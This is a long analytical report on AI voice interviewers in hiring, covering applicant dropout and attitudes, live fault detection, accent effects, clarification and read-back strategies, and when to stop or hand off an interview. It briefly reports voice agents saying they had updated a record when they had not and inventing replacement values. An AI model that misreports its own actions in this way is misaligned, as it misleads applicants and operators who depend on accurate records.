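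The recorded format also put off people employers would want to keep. Among applicants with a degree, 41% continued when they had to record an interview, compared with 87% when they only had to click a link. In a separate experiment with 606 people interested in similar jobs, participants expected the recorded format to be less fair. They also thought more candidates would be invited, which made their own chances look worse.

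The 25% for live AI interviews is the lowest figure, but AI may not be the main cause. Aka and colleagues saw similar rates in two experiments, one for a junior web developer job that drew 34,493 applications. Applicants not sent to the AI interview had no extra task at that stage, and nobody tested a human interview of the same length, so the experiments can't separate dislike of AI from reluctance to spend 40 minutes on one application. CV quality, education, experience and gender together explained less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out.

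The median AI interview in the Philippines took under ten minutes, and applicants only had to answer the phone. These two facts alone could explain much of the difference between the 5% refusal rate there and the 75% dropout rate on the platform.

These completion rates don't measure how often the software fails, because they count an interview as incomplete whether the connection dropped or the person lost interest. To measure failures, an operator has to record the two separately.

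### What applicants make of AI interviewers

Of the 13,079 applicants in the Philippines who chose between Anna, an AI interviewer, and a human recruiter, 78% picked Anna. The choice was partly about waiting, because the booking page offered an AI call at the applicant's convenience and a human one when a recruiter was free. Attitudes to AI seem to have mattered less. Even among people who expected AI to do them more harm than good at work, 65% chose Anna, although this figure comes from a small survey.

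Applicants were about equally satisfied with AI and human interviewers. On a ten-point scale, they rated their willingness to recommend the firm at 8.97 after an AI interview and 8.84 after a human one, not a significant difference. They found the AI less natural to talk to. In written comments, 10% of the AI group mentioned problems with the interview, compared with 13% of the human group. "Sometimes, when I reply, the AI doesn't fully understand me," one applicant interviewed by the AI wrote.

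In the AI group, 3.30% of people said the interviewer had discriminated against them because of their gender, compared with 5.98% in the human group. A lower rate for the AI is plausible, since Anna followed the same guide with everyone. But only 22 people in the human group reported discrimination, and the paper's percentages don't match its printed group sizes unless those sizes count only the people who reported no discrimination.

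All these answers come from the 14% of invited applicants who completed the survey. Applicants whose calls crashed after a minute may have been less likely to fill in a form about interview quality, so the survey probably overrepresents interviews that worked.

Letting applicants choose their interviewer can also hurt them. Those who chose Anna had slightly lower test scores, averaging 47.5 out of 100 in reasoning compared with 49.8 for those who chose a human. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* uses the same experiment to model what happens when an employer treats the choice as a sign of ability. In the model, strong applicants gain, while weaker ones are worse off than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random. The simplest protection is to hide the choice from whoever decides. Recruiters in the Philippines could see the choice for people who applied in person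 but not for those who applied online.

Accounts of one-way AI interviews are much less favourable. *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (Sakib, Rayasam and Dey, 2026) is based on interviews with 17 people who had used them and an analysis of 18,285 Reddit posts, comments and replies. Applicants often expected something like the chatbots they already used, partly because of how companies described the systems, but found the interviews rigid and impersonal. Some looked for workarounds, and neurodivergent applicants described feeling excluded. People acknowledged that the systems were consistent and efficient, but mostly accepted them reluctantly rather than out of trust.

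Reddit is a poor guide to how common these feelings are because the mood varies widely by forum. Complaints of disrespect made up 44% of the relevant entries in r/antiwork, a forum critical of work in general, but 14% in r/careerguidance. Positive comments made up 9% and 26%, respectively. Sakib and colleagues do help explain why someone might complete an AI interview and still resent it. Their findings are also consistent with the 78% in the Philippines who chose to talk to Anna. Anna could reply to an answer, and an applicant who didn't trust it might still choose it over waiting for a recruiter.

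Surveys that ask whether people would avoid AI hiring are harder to use, because people can say they would withdraw without risking a job. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), 1,919 job seekers, three quarters of whom said AI had already evaluated them, judged different ways an employer might use AI. Their average intention to withdraw was 2.52 on a five-point scale, slightly below the midpoint. It was higher among those who doubted the employer's right to decide this way. The Philippine refusals and the dropout rates are better evidence of what people do, though the reasons are less clear.

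### One firm, one country and one kind of job

The Philippine experiment covered 48 job postings at 26 sites, for clients in industries from insurance to retail, but all the jobs were entry-level customer service, where talking clearly on the phone is most of the work. Jabarian, quoted in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, thinks today's voice AI is probably best suited to structured jobs with many applicants.

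The applicants may also have been easier than most for the software to understand. The jobs required fluent English, and Jabarian and Henkel note that the Philippine accent is close to a typical American one. If the software handles applicants' accents or speech disabilities badly, an employer could see more failures and a smaller benefit.

The firm's way of hiring also matters. It had a steady supply of vacancies and could make an offer to anyone above its quality bar, so better interviews could lead to more offers overall. An employer with one vacancy will make one hire however good its interviews are, so better interviews could only help it choose a better person. An applicant whose interview crashed would lose out to someone whose interview worked.

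Human review may have limited the damage from silent failures. Recruiters could check the recording, and they gave Anna's interviews less weight than interviews they conducted themselves. A system that scores applicants itself and rejects the lowest would lack that protection and could do worse with the same interviewer. The higher average number of job offers is even weaker evidence about clinics and benefits offices, where a successful interview means an accurate history or a correct claim and job offers have no real equivalent.

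The 7% figure is also becoming dated, because it comes from the first half of 2025, within months of Anna's launch, and voice systems have improved since. The paper's cost estimates use a crash rate of 5% after a year, which is a guess. A careful operator could do better or worse today, and can only find out by measuring its own failed interviews as a share of all the applicants it invited.

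## Detecting a fault while the interview is running

In the Philippine experiment, Jabarian and Henkel identified the crashed interviews afterwards by having a language model sort the transcripts. This let them count the failures, but it came too late to help the applicants. To help an applicant, the system has to detect a fault within a few turns, using only what it can measure during the call. A crash is fairly easy to detect. Degraded operation, in which the interview continues but some component works worse than it did in testing, is harder to detect.

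### Speech recognition confidence

Many speech recognition services give each word a confidence score between 0 and 1, an estimate of the chance that the word is right. An AI interviewer could flag every word that scores below a threshold. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025) tested this on nine services with 90 three-minute English recordings. Even with the best threshold for each recording, only 41–55% of the flagged words were wrong, depending on the service, and the flags missed 36–64% of the errors. A live system would probably do worse, because finding the best threshold requires a correct transcript.

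Confidence scores don't help with dropped words, because a word that isn't in the transcript has no score. Kuhn and colleagues had to exclude 7,489 dropped words from their analysis for this reason. When speech recognition drops the "not" in "I have not worked nights", every word it keeps may still score highly.

Confidence scores are also least reliable when the sound is worst. In *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025) added speech-like noise to 400 recorded sentences and transcribed them with a mid-sized version of Whisper. The scores stayed fairly reliable in moderate noise. When the noise was much louder than the speech, 10–20% of the words and word fragments were wrong despite a confidence above 0.7. A small add-on program that lowered suspicious scores cut the average share of these confident errors from 11.1% to 6.6% in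 the noisiest conditions.

Average confidence across a recording is more useful than scores for single words. Kuhn and colleagues found that, for all nine services, recordings with lower average confidence had more errors. A run of low-scoring answers can therefore show that the line is bad, even if it can't show which words are wrong.

### Delays, unanswered turns and interruptions

Latency is easy to measure, and a sudden rise suggests that a component or an outside supplier is in trouble. A very short delay can also signal a fault, because the system may have cut the applicant off. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), a study of AI interviews for research, found that people interviewed by voice complained of replies that came too soon as well as too late. Only 55.6% of them had no difficulty giving answers, compared with 79.4% of those who typed. Normal latency doesn't show that the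 system is accurate, since it can produce a wrong transcript without any unusual delay.

A system can also check whether it replied to each of the applicant's turns. In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) tested voice agents from three companies on 278 customer service tasks, using a language model and synthetic speech to play the customer. The agents first heard clear American speech, then handled realistic calls with noise, varied accents and interruptions. The last four rows of the table come from the realistic calls.

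| Measure | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, clear speech | 31% | 49% | 51% |
| Tasks completed, realistic calls | 26% | 35% | 38% |
| Average reaction time | 1.14 s | 0.90 s | 1.15 s |
| Responsiveness (replying to the customer and stopping when interrupted) | 69% | 100% | 83% |
| Interruptions by the agent, per customer turn | 21% | 14% | 84% |
| Correctly ignoring coughs, "mm-hmm" and remarks to other people | 54% | 6% | 57% |

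Measuring only latency would have shown almost no difference between Google's and xAI's agents, although xAI's interrupted four times as often. OpenAI's agent left no turn unanswered, but it also responded to nearly every cough and aside, a fault that a count of unanswered turns would have missed. In an interview, such an agent might treat "hold on", said to a child in the next room, as the applicant's answer.

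These agents date from late 2025 and early 2026. *μ-Bench* (2026) lists newer systems from the same companies, including GPT-Realtime-2, Gemini 3.8 Live and Grok Voice 3.0, so the exact scores are out of date, but newer systems may still fail in the same ways. When two reviewers went through 91 failed calls, they blamed 29 on the agent's reasoning and 26 on its transcription, so a monitor that checked only the sound would have missed many of the failures. In one call, the agent said it had updated the customer's address when it hadn't. An AI interviewer could also say it had saved a correction when it hadn't, and a monitor could catch this by comparing what the interviewer said with the system's log.

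### Repetition, complaints and missing topics

Software can detect repeated questions by comparing each new question with the earlier ones. Even a simple rule against saying the same phrase three times in a row would have caught the "vertical bar Pilates" loop early. Such a rule can miss a reworded question, and it can raise a false alarm when the applicant asks to hear a question again.

Repetition can also be an early sign of a wider collapse. In *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026) tested five models that listen and speak at the same time. All of them eventually broke down or reached the maximum conversation length they could handle. One was repeating itself after six minutes, silent after nine and talking gibberish after 13, well within a 30-minute interview. The researchers counted a model as silent from the first of two consecutive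 minutes with fewer than three words, which is sensible for research but far too slow for a live interview. Simple fixes eliminated the gibberish in two of the models, so commercial systems may not have this fault.

Applicants sometimes report the fault, with phrases such as "I can't hear you" or "I already told you that". A list of such phrases will catch the most common complaints. *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!* (Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues, 2024) compared a keyword list with a language model on conversations from a working customer service system. The language model scored 16% higher on a measure that counts both missed complaints and false alarms.

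But many unhappy people say very little. In *Does the Voice Matter?*, Michael, Ellis and colleagues (2026) studied follow-up calls to eye patients by a voice agent from Ufonia, the company that employs most of them. About 59% of the patients' turns were one or two words long. Human listeners labelled 39 one-word turns as frustrated, and five language models that read the transcripts caught only three or four of them.

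Audio helped only under some conditions. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 23 of the 39 when instructed to pay attention to how the patient spoke, but only four without that instruction. The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash did slightly worse with audio than with the transcript, even with the instruction. An operator therefore has to test its own combination of model and instructions. Frustration is also only indirect evidence of a fault, because a patient may dislike the question and a job candidate may hide their annoyance.

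The list of planned topics gives another check. Jabarian and Henkel counted a topic as covered only if the interviewer asked about it and the applicant replied with at least three meaningful words, including a keyword for that topic. They applied this rule after the interviews, but an AI interviewer could apply a similar one before the interview ends and find that it has no answer about, say, working hours. The rule would need exceptions, because "yes" is a complete answer to "Can you work nights?". In *InterviewPlayground*, Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026) use a language model instead of keywords to judge which planned topics the answers covered. Both methods can detect a lost answer, but they usually count a topic as covered even if the answer is wrong.

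A changed model version is the only warning that can come before the interview starts. The system can compare the versions it will use with those the operator tested, and monitor more closely if they differ. The check misses changes when a supplier updates a model but keeps its name. A new version may also work well, so a change alone doesn't show a fault.

### Why the interviewing model needs a separate monitor

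Asking the interviewing model whether it has understood may not reveal a speech recognition error. In a system with separate speech recognition, the model receives only text, and nothing in "I have worked nights since March" shows that a word is missing. A model that takes in audio directly avoids this problem, but the agents Ray and colleagues tested, which work this way, still misheard names that customers had spelled out letter by letter.

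The model's own replies can make an early mistake worse, because they become part of the text it works from. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested 15 language models on the same tasks with all the information in one message and with it spread over several. Performance was 39% lower on average when the information was spread out. Once a model had made a mistake, it usually did not recover.

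Later models still have this weakness, to varying degrees. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, report it even in the strongest models, while *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found at least one that kept nearly all of its performance. The type of task also matters. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), all five models got worse over several turns, but they declined least when writing a summary. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), GPT-5's average score on patients' medical questions fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on later ones.

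Researchers disagree about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models have the ability but misjudge what the user wants. If they are right, developers might be able to fix the problem with better instructions, but the cause makes little difference to an applicant whose interviewer has already misunderstood something.

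The most worrying result for live monitoring is that a conversation can sound consistent while the facts in it are mostly wrong. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) describes a test in which three models kept track of facts such as stock levels over 100 turns, and a separate program knew the right answer at every turn. The models' accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within 20 turns, although the questions got no harder. The logical coherence of their replies fell far less. When GPT-4o-mini, one of the three, answered the same question several times, its answers even became more alike.

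The models in that study were fairly old or small, and keeping a running stock count is probably harder than remembering someone's work history. Accuracy was 0.52 to 0.59 higher when the models received a correct summary of the facts instead of the full conversation. An AI interviewer has no program to supply the right answers, but it can keep a separate list of facts the applicant has confirmed.

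A monitor is most useful when it has information that the interviewing model lacks, such as the audio, confidence scores, timing and system logs. A second language model that reads only the same faulty transcript will probably also fail to detect the missing "not".

### Research on dialogue breakdown

Researchers have worked for years on detecting "dialogue breakdown". Ghassel, Li and Zhu (2025), in *Detect, Explain, Escalate*, define it as a loss of coherence, relevance or flow between a person and a conversational system. In one of their examples, an assistant says it is nice to shop alone and, two turns later, that it is fun to go with somebody. Several people label each of the system's remarks, and a remark counts as a breakdown if at least half of them label it an actual or possible breakdown.

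The labels let researchers train and test detectors. Ghassel and colleagues trained a small language model cheap enough to run on every turn, and passed cases to a larger model only when necessary, which cut running costs by 54%. Accuracy is still a problem, partly because people disagree about what counts as a breakdown. The language-model detector in *ChatChecker* (2025) misclassified about 33% of English cases and 15% of Japanese ones. Today's models may do better, but those error rates would be far too high for an alarm that interrupts an interview after a single bad turn.

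Another difficulty is that clear signs of a failure can appear late in a conversation. Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*, had three language models rate how relevant each turn in a failed conversation was to the failure. In customer support, only 4.7% of turns were highly relevant, and the first came 73% of the way through on average. In appointment booking, the figures were 5.4% and 84%. At those rates, the first clear sign in a 40-turn interview would come at around turn 29 or turn 34, leaving little time to recover.

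Their own monitor learned from past conversations that had succeeded or failed, without anyone labelling the individual turns. At its best, it predicted the outcome correctly in about 80% of cases in both settings, compared with about 70% for a simpler method. It was also at least 31 times faster than asking GPT-5.2 after every turn, which matters when the applicant is waiting for a reply. But the failed conversations it learned from had known bad endings, such as an unsolved problem or a missed booking. An interview with a wrong transcript may end politely and count as a success.

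### Adding up weak signals

One slow reply or one low-confidence answer means little, but several close together may mean that something is wrong. A running sum turns this idea into a rule:

S = max(0, previous S + x − k)

The system keeps a running score, S, which starts at zero. After each turn, x is 1 if the turn looked bad and 0 if it didn't. The system adds x to S and subtracts k, a small allowance for the bad turns that happen in any normal interview. S never falls below zero, so a long run of good turns can't offset later bad ones and hide a fault. The alarm sounds when S rises above a limit, h.

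Suppose k is 0.3, h is 1.5, and the second, third and fifth turns of an interview look bad:

| Turn | x | Calculation | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 + 0 − 0.3, raised to zero | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 + 1 − 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.7 + 1 − 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.4 + 0 − 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.1 + 1 − 0.3 | 1.8 (alarm) |

With these settings, two bad turns can't set off the alarm, even in a row, but three will if there is no more than one good turn among them. If a fault makes half of all turns look bad at random, the alarm sounds after about eight turns on average. A higher h would cause fewer false alarms but make the applicant wait longer for help.

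Statisticians call this method CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". It dates from a 1954 paper by Page. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends the same general approach for monitoring language models, which is to reduce a complicated system to a series of scores and watch for a change. The choice of score matters a great deal. Şenol tried CUSUM and four other detectors on measures of how consistent and coherent the models' answers were, and none gave a reliable early warning across models. Even 100 turns were only enough to reveal very large drops in quality.

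A running sum therefore works best for faults that affect many turns, such as a noisy line or a component that is working poorly. Serious events, such as a dropped call or several seconds of speech that produced no text, need an immediate alarm. A single "not" missing from the transcript will never push the sum over the limit.

### How many alarms are real

A detector can be quite accurate and still give mostly false alarms. Suppose it catches 90% of faulty interviews and gives a false alarm in 5% of the others. The table shows the results for 10,000 interviews if 7% were faulty, the rate of AI system failures in the Philippine transcripts, and if only 1% were.

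| | 7% faulty | 1% faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty interviews | 700 | 100 |
| Real alarms (90% of faulty interviews) | 630 | 90 |
| False alarms (5% of sound interviews) | 465 | 495 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 58% | 15% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. When faults are rare, many more interviews are sound and can set off a false alarm, so false alarms outnumber real ones. An operator that improves its software should therefore expect a larger share of its alarms to be false. Staff who see that 85% of alarms are false may start to ignore them all, including the 90 real ones.

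A false alarm rate of 5% per interview is also hard to achieve. If an interview has 40 turns and the system checks each one independently, the false alarm rate per turn has to be about 0.13%, or one in 780. None of the breakdown detectors described above comes close to that, which is another reason to combine evidence from several turns.

A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If a second detector with the same accuracy examined the 585 alarms in the right-hand column, it would confirm 81 of the real ones and about 25 of the false ones. About 77% of the remaining alarms would be real, but the two checks together would miss 19 faulty interviews instead of ten. This works only if the detectors make different mistakes, for example because one uses the audio and the other the text. The second check could also be a question to the applicant, such as whether the sound is clear. If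 responding to an alarm takes so little effort, an operator can accept many false alarms.

### Alarms that sound more often for some accents

Alarms based on speech recognition will probably sound more often for people whose accents it handles badly. *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) describes a system that got 2.4% of words wrong on a standard test and 34.3% across 12 more varied groups of speakers. If an operator sets the alarm threshold using speech like that in the standard test, the alarm could sound constantly for speakers in those groups.

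A running sum can magnify the difference. With the settings used above, if 10% of fault-free turns look bad at random, a false alarm occurs about once every 330 turns, or once in about eight interviews of 40 turns. If an accent raises that share to 20%, false alarms occur more than six times as often, about once every 50 turns, or nearly once per interview.

More alarms are not necessarily unfair. If the software understands an applicant less well, an alarm may be the only way they get help. In tests by Ray and colleagues, accents alone cut the share of retail tasks that xAI's agent completed from 48% to 30%, while Google's fell only from 45% to 44%. The accents were synthetic, so these figures are only indicative, but a monitor on xAI's agent should have sounded more often for those callers. An alarm is unfair when it interrupts an interview that was going well, or when a recruiter treats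 it as a sign of poor communication.

Missed faults are easier to overlook than false alarms. Speech recognition may assign high confidence to a wrong transcription of an unfamiliar accent, so the alarm doesn't go off for the people who need it most. Setting a higher alarm threshold for one accent would reduce its false alarms but would also hide more of its real faults. An operator can tell which problem it has by checking recordings from each group and counting both false alarms and missed faults. This check is separate from comparing how many people in each group pass the interview.

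### Faults that only a human listener will find

Some failures set off no alarm. When a "not" is missing from the transcript, latency can still be normal, confidence scores high and the topic covered, and the applicant may have no complaint. The most dependable way to find such an error is for a person to check the transcript against the recording.

Nobody can check every interview's recording against its transcript, so the operator has to take a sample. The sample must include interviews that set off no alarm, because checking only the alarms would show how many were false but not how many faults the monitor had missed. It is better for listeners to write down what they hear in the important answers before they read the transcript, since a plausible wrong word is easy to accept once they have seen it.

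A small sample can miss serious errors. If 1% of interviews contain a serious silent error, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one, while a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. The operator can check more interviews after a model change, or when many answers have low confidence scores, as long as it also keeps the random sample.

Human listeners make mistakes too. Three people labelled frustration in the eye patients' calls for Michael and colleagues, and all three agreed on 78.5% of turns. Frustration is harder to judge than whether someone said "not", but a second listener is still worthwhile when an unclear answer could affect the result.

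Checking a sample of interviews will normally find an error only after the applicant has hung up, but it can still help that applicant if it happens before the operator makes a decision. In a hiring campaign that runs for weeks, daily checks could also reveal a recurring fault before most applicants have been interviewed.

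## What the system should say and do when it is unsure or faulty

Detecting a fault only helps the applicant if the AI interviewer then responds well. It can ask again in other words, read the answer back, offer another channel, say plainly that the system has a fault, pause, or stop. These responses are listed roughly from least to most disruptive, so a single doubtful answer calls for one of the first and a failing component for one of the last. The system shouldn't work through all six while the applicant waits, because some may not help. For example, asking again is pointless if speech recognition has stopped working.

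Repair, an attempt to fix a misunderstanding, is a normal part of conversation. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) cites a survey of twelve languages in which people began a repair about once every 1.4 minutes. An AI interviewer that never asks for clarification is probably guessing some of the time. It can't rely on applicants to start repairs, because people's willingness to do so depends on whom they think they are talking to, and someone who wants a job may not challenge an odd question.

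### Asking again in other words

When an answer is unclear but the line otherwise works, the system should check whether it already has the missing detail before asking again. *Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress* (2026) describes a delivery request in which a short dropout erases the "fifteen" in the address. The agent needs to ask only if neither the rest of the recording nor the context supplies the number. In an interview, relying on context is risky when the missing word could change the result, because a language model can easily fill the gap with something plausible but wrong.

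A narrow question saves the applicant from repeating a whole answer. Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026), in *Ask, Don't Guess*, built a system that quotes the words on either side of a doubtful passage and asks the speaker to repeat what came between them. On recordings of meetings and dinner parties, this cut the word error rate by up to 24%, which would lower a rate of 20% to about 15%. The system assigns a penalty to each interruption and each repeated word, and asks only when the expected reduction in errors outweighs the penalties.

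The method assumes that the speaker repeats the words with clearer audio, which an applicant on a bad line may not be able to do. It also misses many errors. When 70% of its flags were correct, it found between 10% and 49% of the errors, depending on the recordings.

The best example from real interviews is a telephone survey described in *AI Telephone Surveying* (Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues, 2025). VKL Research built an AI interviewer and tested it on 104 American adults from a survey panel, in March 2025 and again in April. In March, if someone answered "liberal" when the options were "somewhat liberal" and "very liberal", the software recorded "somewhat liberal". By April it asked which one the person meant. It also responded to "don't know" by gently asking, once, for the person's best attempt.

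Among people who answered at least one question, 32% finished the survey in March and 73% in April. The increase can't be attributed entirely to the clarifying questions, because the developers had also reduced delays and improved speech recognition, the survey questions were different, and the April calls took place on weekdays instead of over a weekend. Some people in April also got a much shorter survey. Among those who got the long version, 57% finished, but even that figure is rough because only 41 people started the April survey.

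When someone answers "don't know", asking one more time is a sensible limit. "Don't know" is often the true answer, and a patient who feels pressed for the date a pain began may make one up. Leybzon and colleagues warn that an interviewer that is too strict about which answers it accepts can frustrate people until they hang up, while one that accepts anything collects poor data.

Several rounds of questions can still help. *Proactive for Uncertainty* (2026) reports an example in which the word error rate of a garbled message fell from 41.0% to 2.4% as the system asked about one passage after another. In another example, the speaker spelled out "D-U-N-Z-O" and the system still wrote "Zoe". Both examples were selected, so they don't show how often either outcome occurs. If an applicant has spelled out a name and the software still has it wrong, a third request in the same form is unlikely to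 help, and the interviewer should try another method.

The system should also avoid questions that suggest an answer. A tired applicant may say yes to "So you have worked nights since March?" even if it isn't true, so the system should ask "When did you last work nights?" instead.

Clarifying questions have also helped in a public service. GOV.UK Chat is a British government assistant that answers questions about taxes, benefits and visas. It doesn't interview people, but it faces the same problem of unclear language. According to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), some people in an early trial phrased questions in ways the assistant couldn't answer with confidence, and some got no answer. The developers then let it ask what the person meant. It now answers 88% of questions within its scope, though the agency gives no earlier figure for comparison.

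### Reading the answer back

Reading an answer back is useful for facts that have to be exactly right, such as a date, a medicine or a statement that the applicant has *not* done something. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing voice agents, reasonably requires an agent to clear up doubtful names, codes and values before a step it can't undo, but not before a simple lookup. In an interview, the equivalent step is submitting the record for a score or a decision.

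Today's voice agents are bad at correcting their own mistakes. *τ-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) tested systems from OpenAI, Google and xAI on 200 short calls in which the agent had to fill a gap in a record. The first value the agent captured was wrong in 42–69% of cases, depending on the system. When an agent checked a wrong value, it ended up with the right one only 24–37% of the time. It often kept the error or made up a replacement.

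Across the systems, the final value was correct for 10% of initial errors when the agent did no checking, 26% when it only read the value back, and 35% when it both read the value back and asked for the spelling. The agents chose when to check, so these differences may partly reflect which errors they checked.

A fixed routine worked better than leaving the choice to the model. Ray and Barres instructed the agents to ask for the value, spell it or read it back, correct it, and confirm it before saving. The share of correct values on ordinary calls rose by 15 to 37 percentage points. The routine added 21–28 seconds to each call, so checking ten facts this way might add about four minutes to an interview. The extra time is worthwhile for the few facts that could decide the outcome, but checking every answer would be exhausting.

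Without the routine, the agents got dates right under all three test conditions (ordinary, noisy and full of interruptions) 60% of the time, but names of medicines only 2% of the time. A clinic should not trust a spoken list of medicines just because the software handles appointment dates well. The agents also made no extra effort with the voices they understood worst.

These results may overstate how well the method works, because the callers were simulations that spelled accurately and corrected every faulty read-back. A nervous applicant may say "yes" to a wrong version to avoid seeming difficult. For the most important facts, the interviewer can ask again later, without suggesting an answer, and compare the two replies.

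The system must also update the record when an applicant corrects it. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes between stopping the speech, recovering the conversation and cancelling an action, and notes that a system can do one without the others. An AI interviewer may stop talking when the applicant says "no, not March" and still save "March". It should read back the saved value after a correction, because acknowledging the correction does not show that the record has changed.

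### Offering text or another channel

If the problem is the audio or how the software handles the applicant's voice, more talking may only repeat the problem. In Ray and Barres's tests, a text version of the agent completed all 200 tasks, which suggests that speech caused nearly all the difficulty. The applicant could type just the name the system is unsure of and then go back to talking. A phone keypad works for numbers and yes-or-no questions.

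Switching to text can cause problems for applicants who type slowly, have dyslexia or are on a phone with no data. Typed answers also tend to be shorter, and a model that scores them may mark the applicant down for that. The interviewer should offer the switch and let the applicant refuse, and the record should show which answers were typed and why.

The offer to switch must not depend on the broken component. If speech recognition has failed, the system can't understand a spoken "yes, let's switch", and if the language model has failed, the system can't compose an explanation. A recorded message and a keypad option work in both cases.

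### Saying plainly that the system has a fault

The AI interviewer should say that it has a fault when it has lost an answer, when the trouble continues past one answer, or when the applicant has obviously noticed. "Sorry, I didn't catch that" is fine once, but after the fourth time it suggests that the applicant is speaking badly, and many people will respond by speaking louder and more stiffly.

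A useful message tells the applicant what is missing and what happens next: "Our system did not record your last answer. Please give it again, or I can arrange for a person to call you." It should also say that the fault won't count against the applicant, but only if the operator has made sure of that.

A message about a fault can mislead when it names a cause that the system hasn't established. "Your connection is poor" blames the applicant and may be false, since a missing transcript looks much the same whether the connection or the transcription supplier failed. Sending a message after every weak alarm would also do harm, because repeated warnings that the system may be broken will make it hard for the applicant to concentrate. A question such as "Can you hear me clearly?" is enough until there is better evidence of a fault.

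### Pausing and stopping

A pause is appropriate when the problem may be temporary, such as drilling outside the window or a supplier that has been slow for a few seconds. Leybzon and colleagues describe a call in which a person asked for a moment to find a quieter place, and the AI interviewer waited and then finished the survey.

In some of the March calls, the software and the person were each waiting for the other to speak. The developers fixed this by having the software prompt the person whenever the line went quiet. When the system plans a pause, it needs to say how long the pause will last and have a plan for what follows, because otherwise the applicant can't tell the pause from a dropped call. It also has to suspend any timer that would mark the applicant as absent.

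Stopping the interview is appropriate when a fault persists or makes the record unreliable, even if the conversation sounds fine. It is the safest response if a person takes over. Otherwise it may be the worst, because the applicant may be recorded as not having finished. GOV.UK Chat, for example, doesn't yet offer a handover to a person. Some users wanted an adviser who could see their personal information, and the Government Digital Service is working on a handover to departments' support staff. An AI interviewer should have a handover to a person, or at least a new appointment, ready in case it has to stop.

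### When to stop

A simple rule balances the human interviewer's time wasted by stopping too early against the harm to the applicant from stopping too late. Let p be the probability that the interview has a serious fault, L the loss if a faulty interview continues, and H the loss from a handoff, which is the same whether or not the fault is real.

Average cost of continuing = p × L

Cost of a handoff = H

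Stop when p × L > H, which means p > H / L

L and H can be in dollars or any other unit, as long as it is the same for both. If H is 5 and L is 50, the threshold is 5 / 50, or 10%. At a fault probability of 8%, the average loss from continuing is 4, less than the 5 for a handoff. At 12% it is 6, so the interview should stop.

A 10% threshold can make sense even though most of the interviews that stop near it were fine, which can feel wrong to the people running the system. Only 15% of the earlier detector's alarms were real (90 out of 585). If each handoff counts as 5 and each missed failure as 50, handing off after every alarm totals 585 × 5, or 2,925, while ignoring them all totals 90 × 50, or 4,500.

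A quick question to the applicant can be better than either. Suppose it costs 0.5 and fixes a quarter of faults, which is about what voice agents manage when they check a wrong value. Three quarters of the loss would remain, so asking costs 0.5 + 37.5p on average:

| Probability of a fault | Carry on (50p) | Ask (0.5 + 37.5p) | Hand off | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0 | 1.25 | 5 | Carry on |
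| 8% | 4.0 | 3.5 | 5 | Ask |
| 15% | 7.5 | 6.1 | 5 | Hand off |

With these numbers, asking the applicant is best when the probability is between 4% and 12%. Having that option raises the threshold for a handoff only slightly, from 10% to 12%. If the applicant's reply changes the probability, the system should calculate again.

The rule assumes that a handoff prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only half, because the human interviewer works from the same damaged transcript, the threshold doubles to 20%. L also varies within an interview. A wrong answer about the right to work could end the application, so the system should stop or check sooner when it is unsure of a fact like that than when it might lose a remark about the weather, which does no harm.

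### Who decides what a faulty interview costs

The operator normally sets L and has an incentive to set it too low. It pays for every handoff and knows what each one costs, but most of the loss from a bad interview falls on the applicant, and the operator may never learn of it. An employer with hundreds of similar candidates loses little when it wrongly rejects one. If the employer in the example counts only its own loss and sets L at 20, the threshold rises to 25%. It would then ignore all 585 of those alarms and calculate that it was saving money.

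Operators can usually choose a threshold without writing down a value for L, but the threshold implies one, since L = H / threshold. If a human interview costs $2.48, as in the low-wage estimates from the Philippines, an operator that stops only when a fault is at least 50% likely values a lost interview at $4.96. It is worth asking operators for this figure because few would defend $4.96 in public.

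A very high L would also be a mistake. A handoff can delay the applicant, and if the human interviewer has no free slot for two weeks, the job may be gone by then. In the Philippines, applicants assigned to the AI interviewer were more likely to get an offer, so moving someone out of a sound AI interview doesn't necessarily help them. H should include these harms to the applicant as well as those to the operator. The system can reduce the guesswork by telling applicants about the doubt and letting them choose, since they know best how a delay would affect them. This doesn't work for a fault they can't assess, such as a low-confidence transcript they have never seen.

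### Do models report their own failures?

Everything above depends on the AI interviewer reporting faults truthfully. Recent tests suggest that language models do this well when the surrounding software returns a clear error, and much less well when it doesn't.

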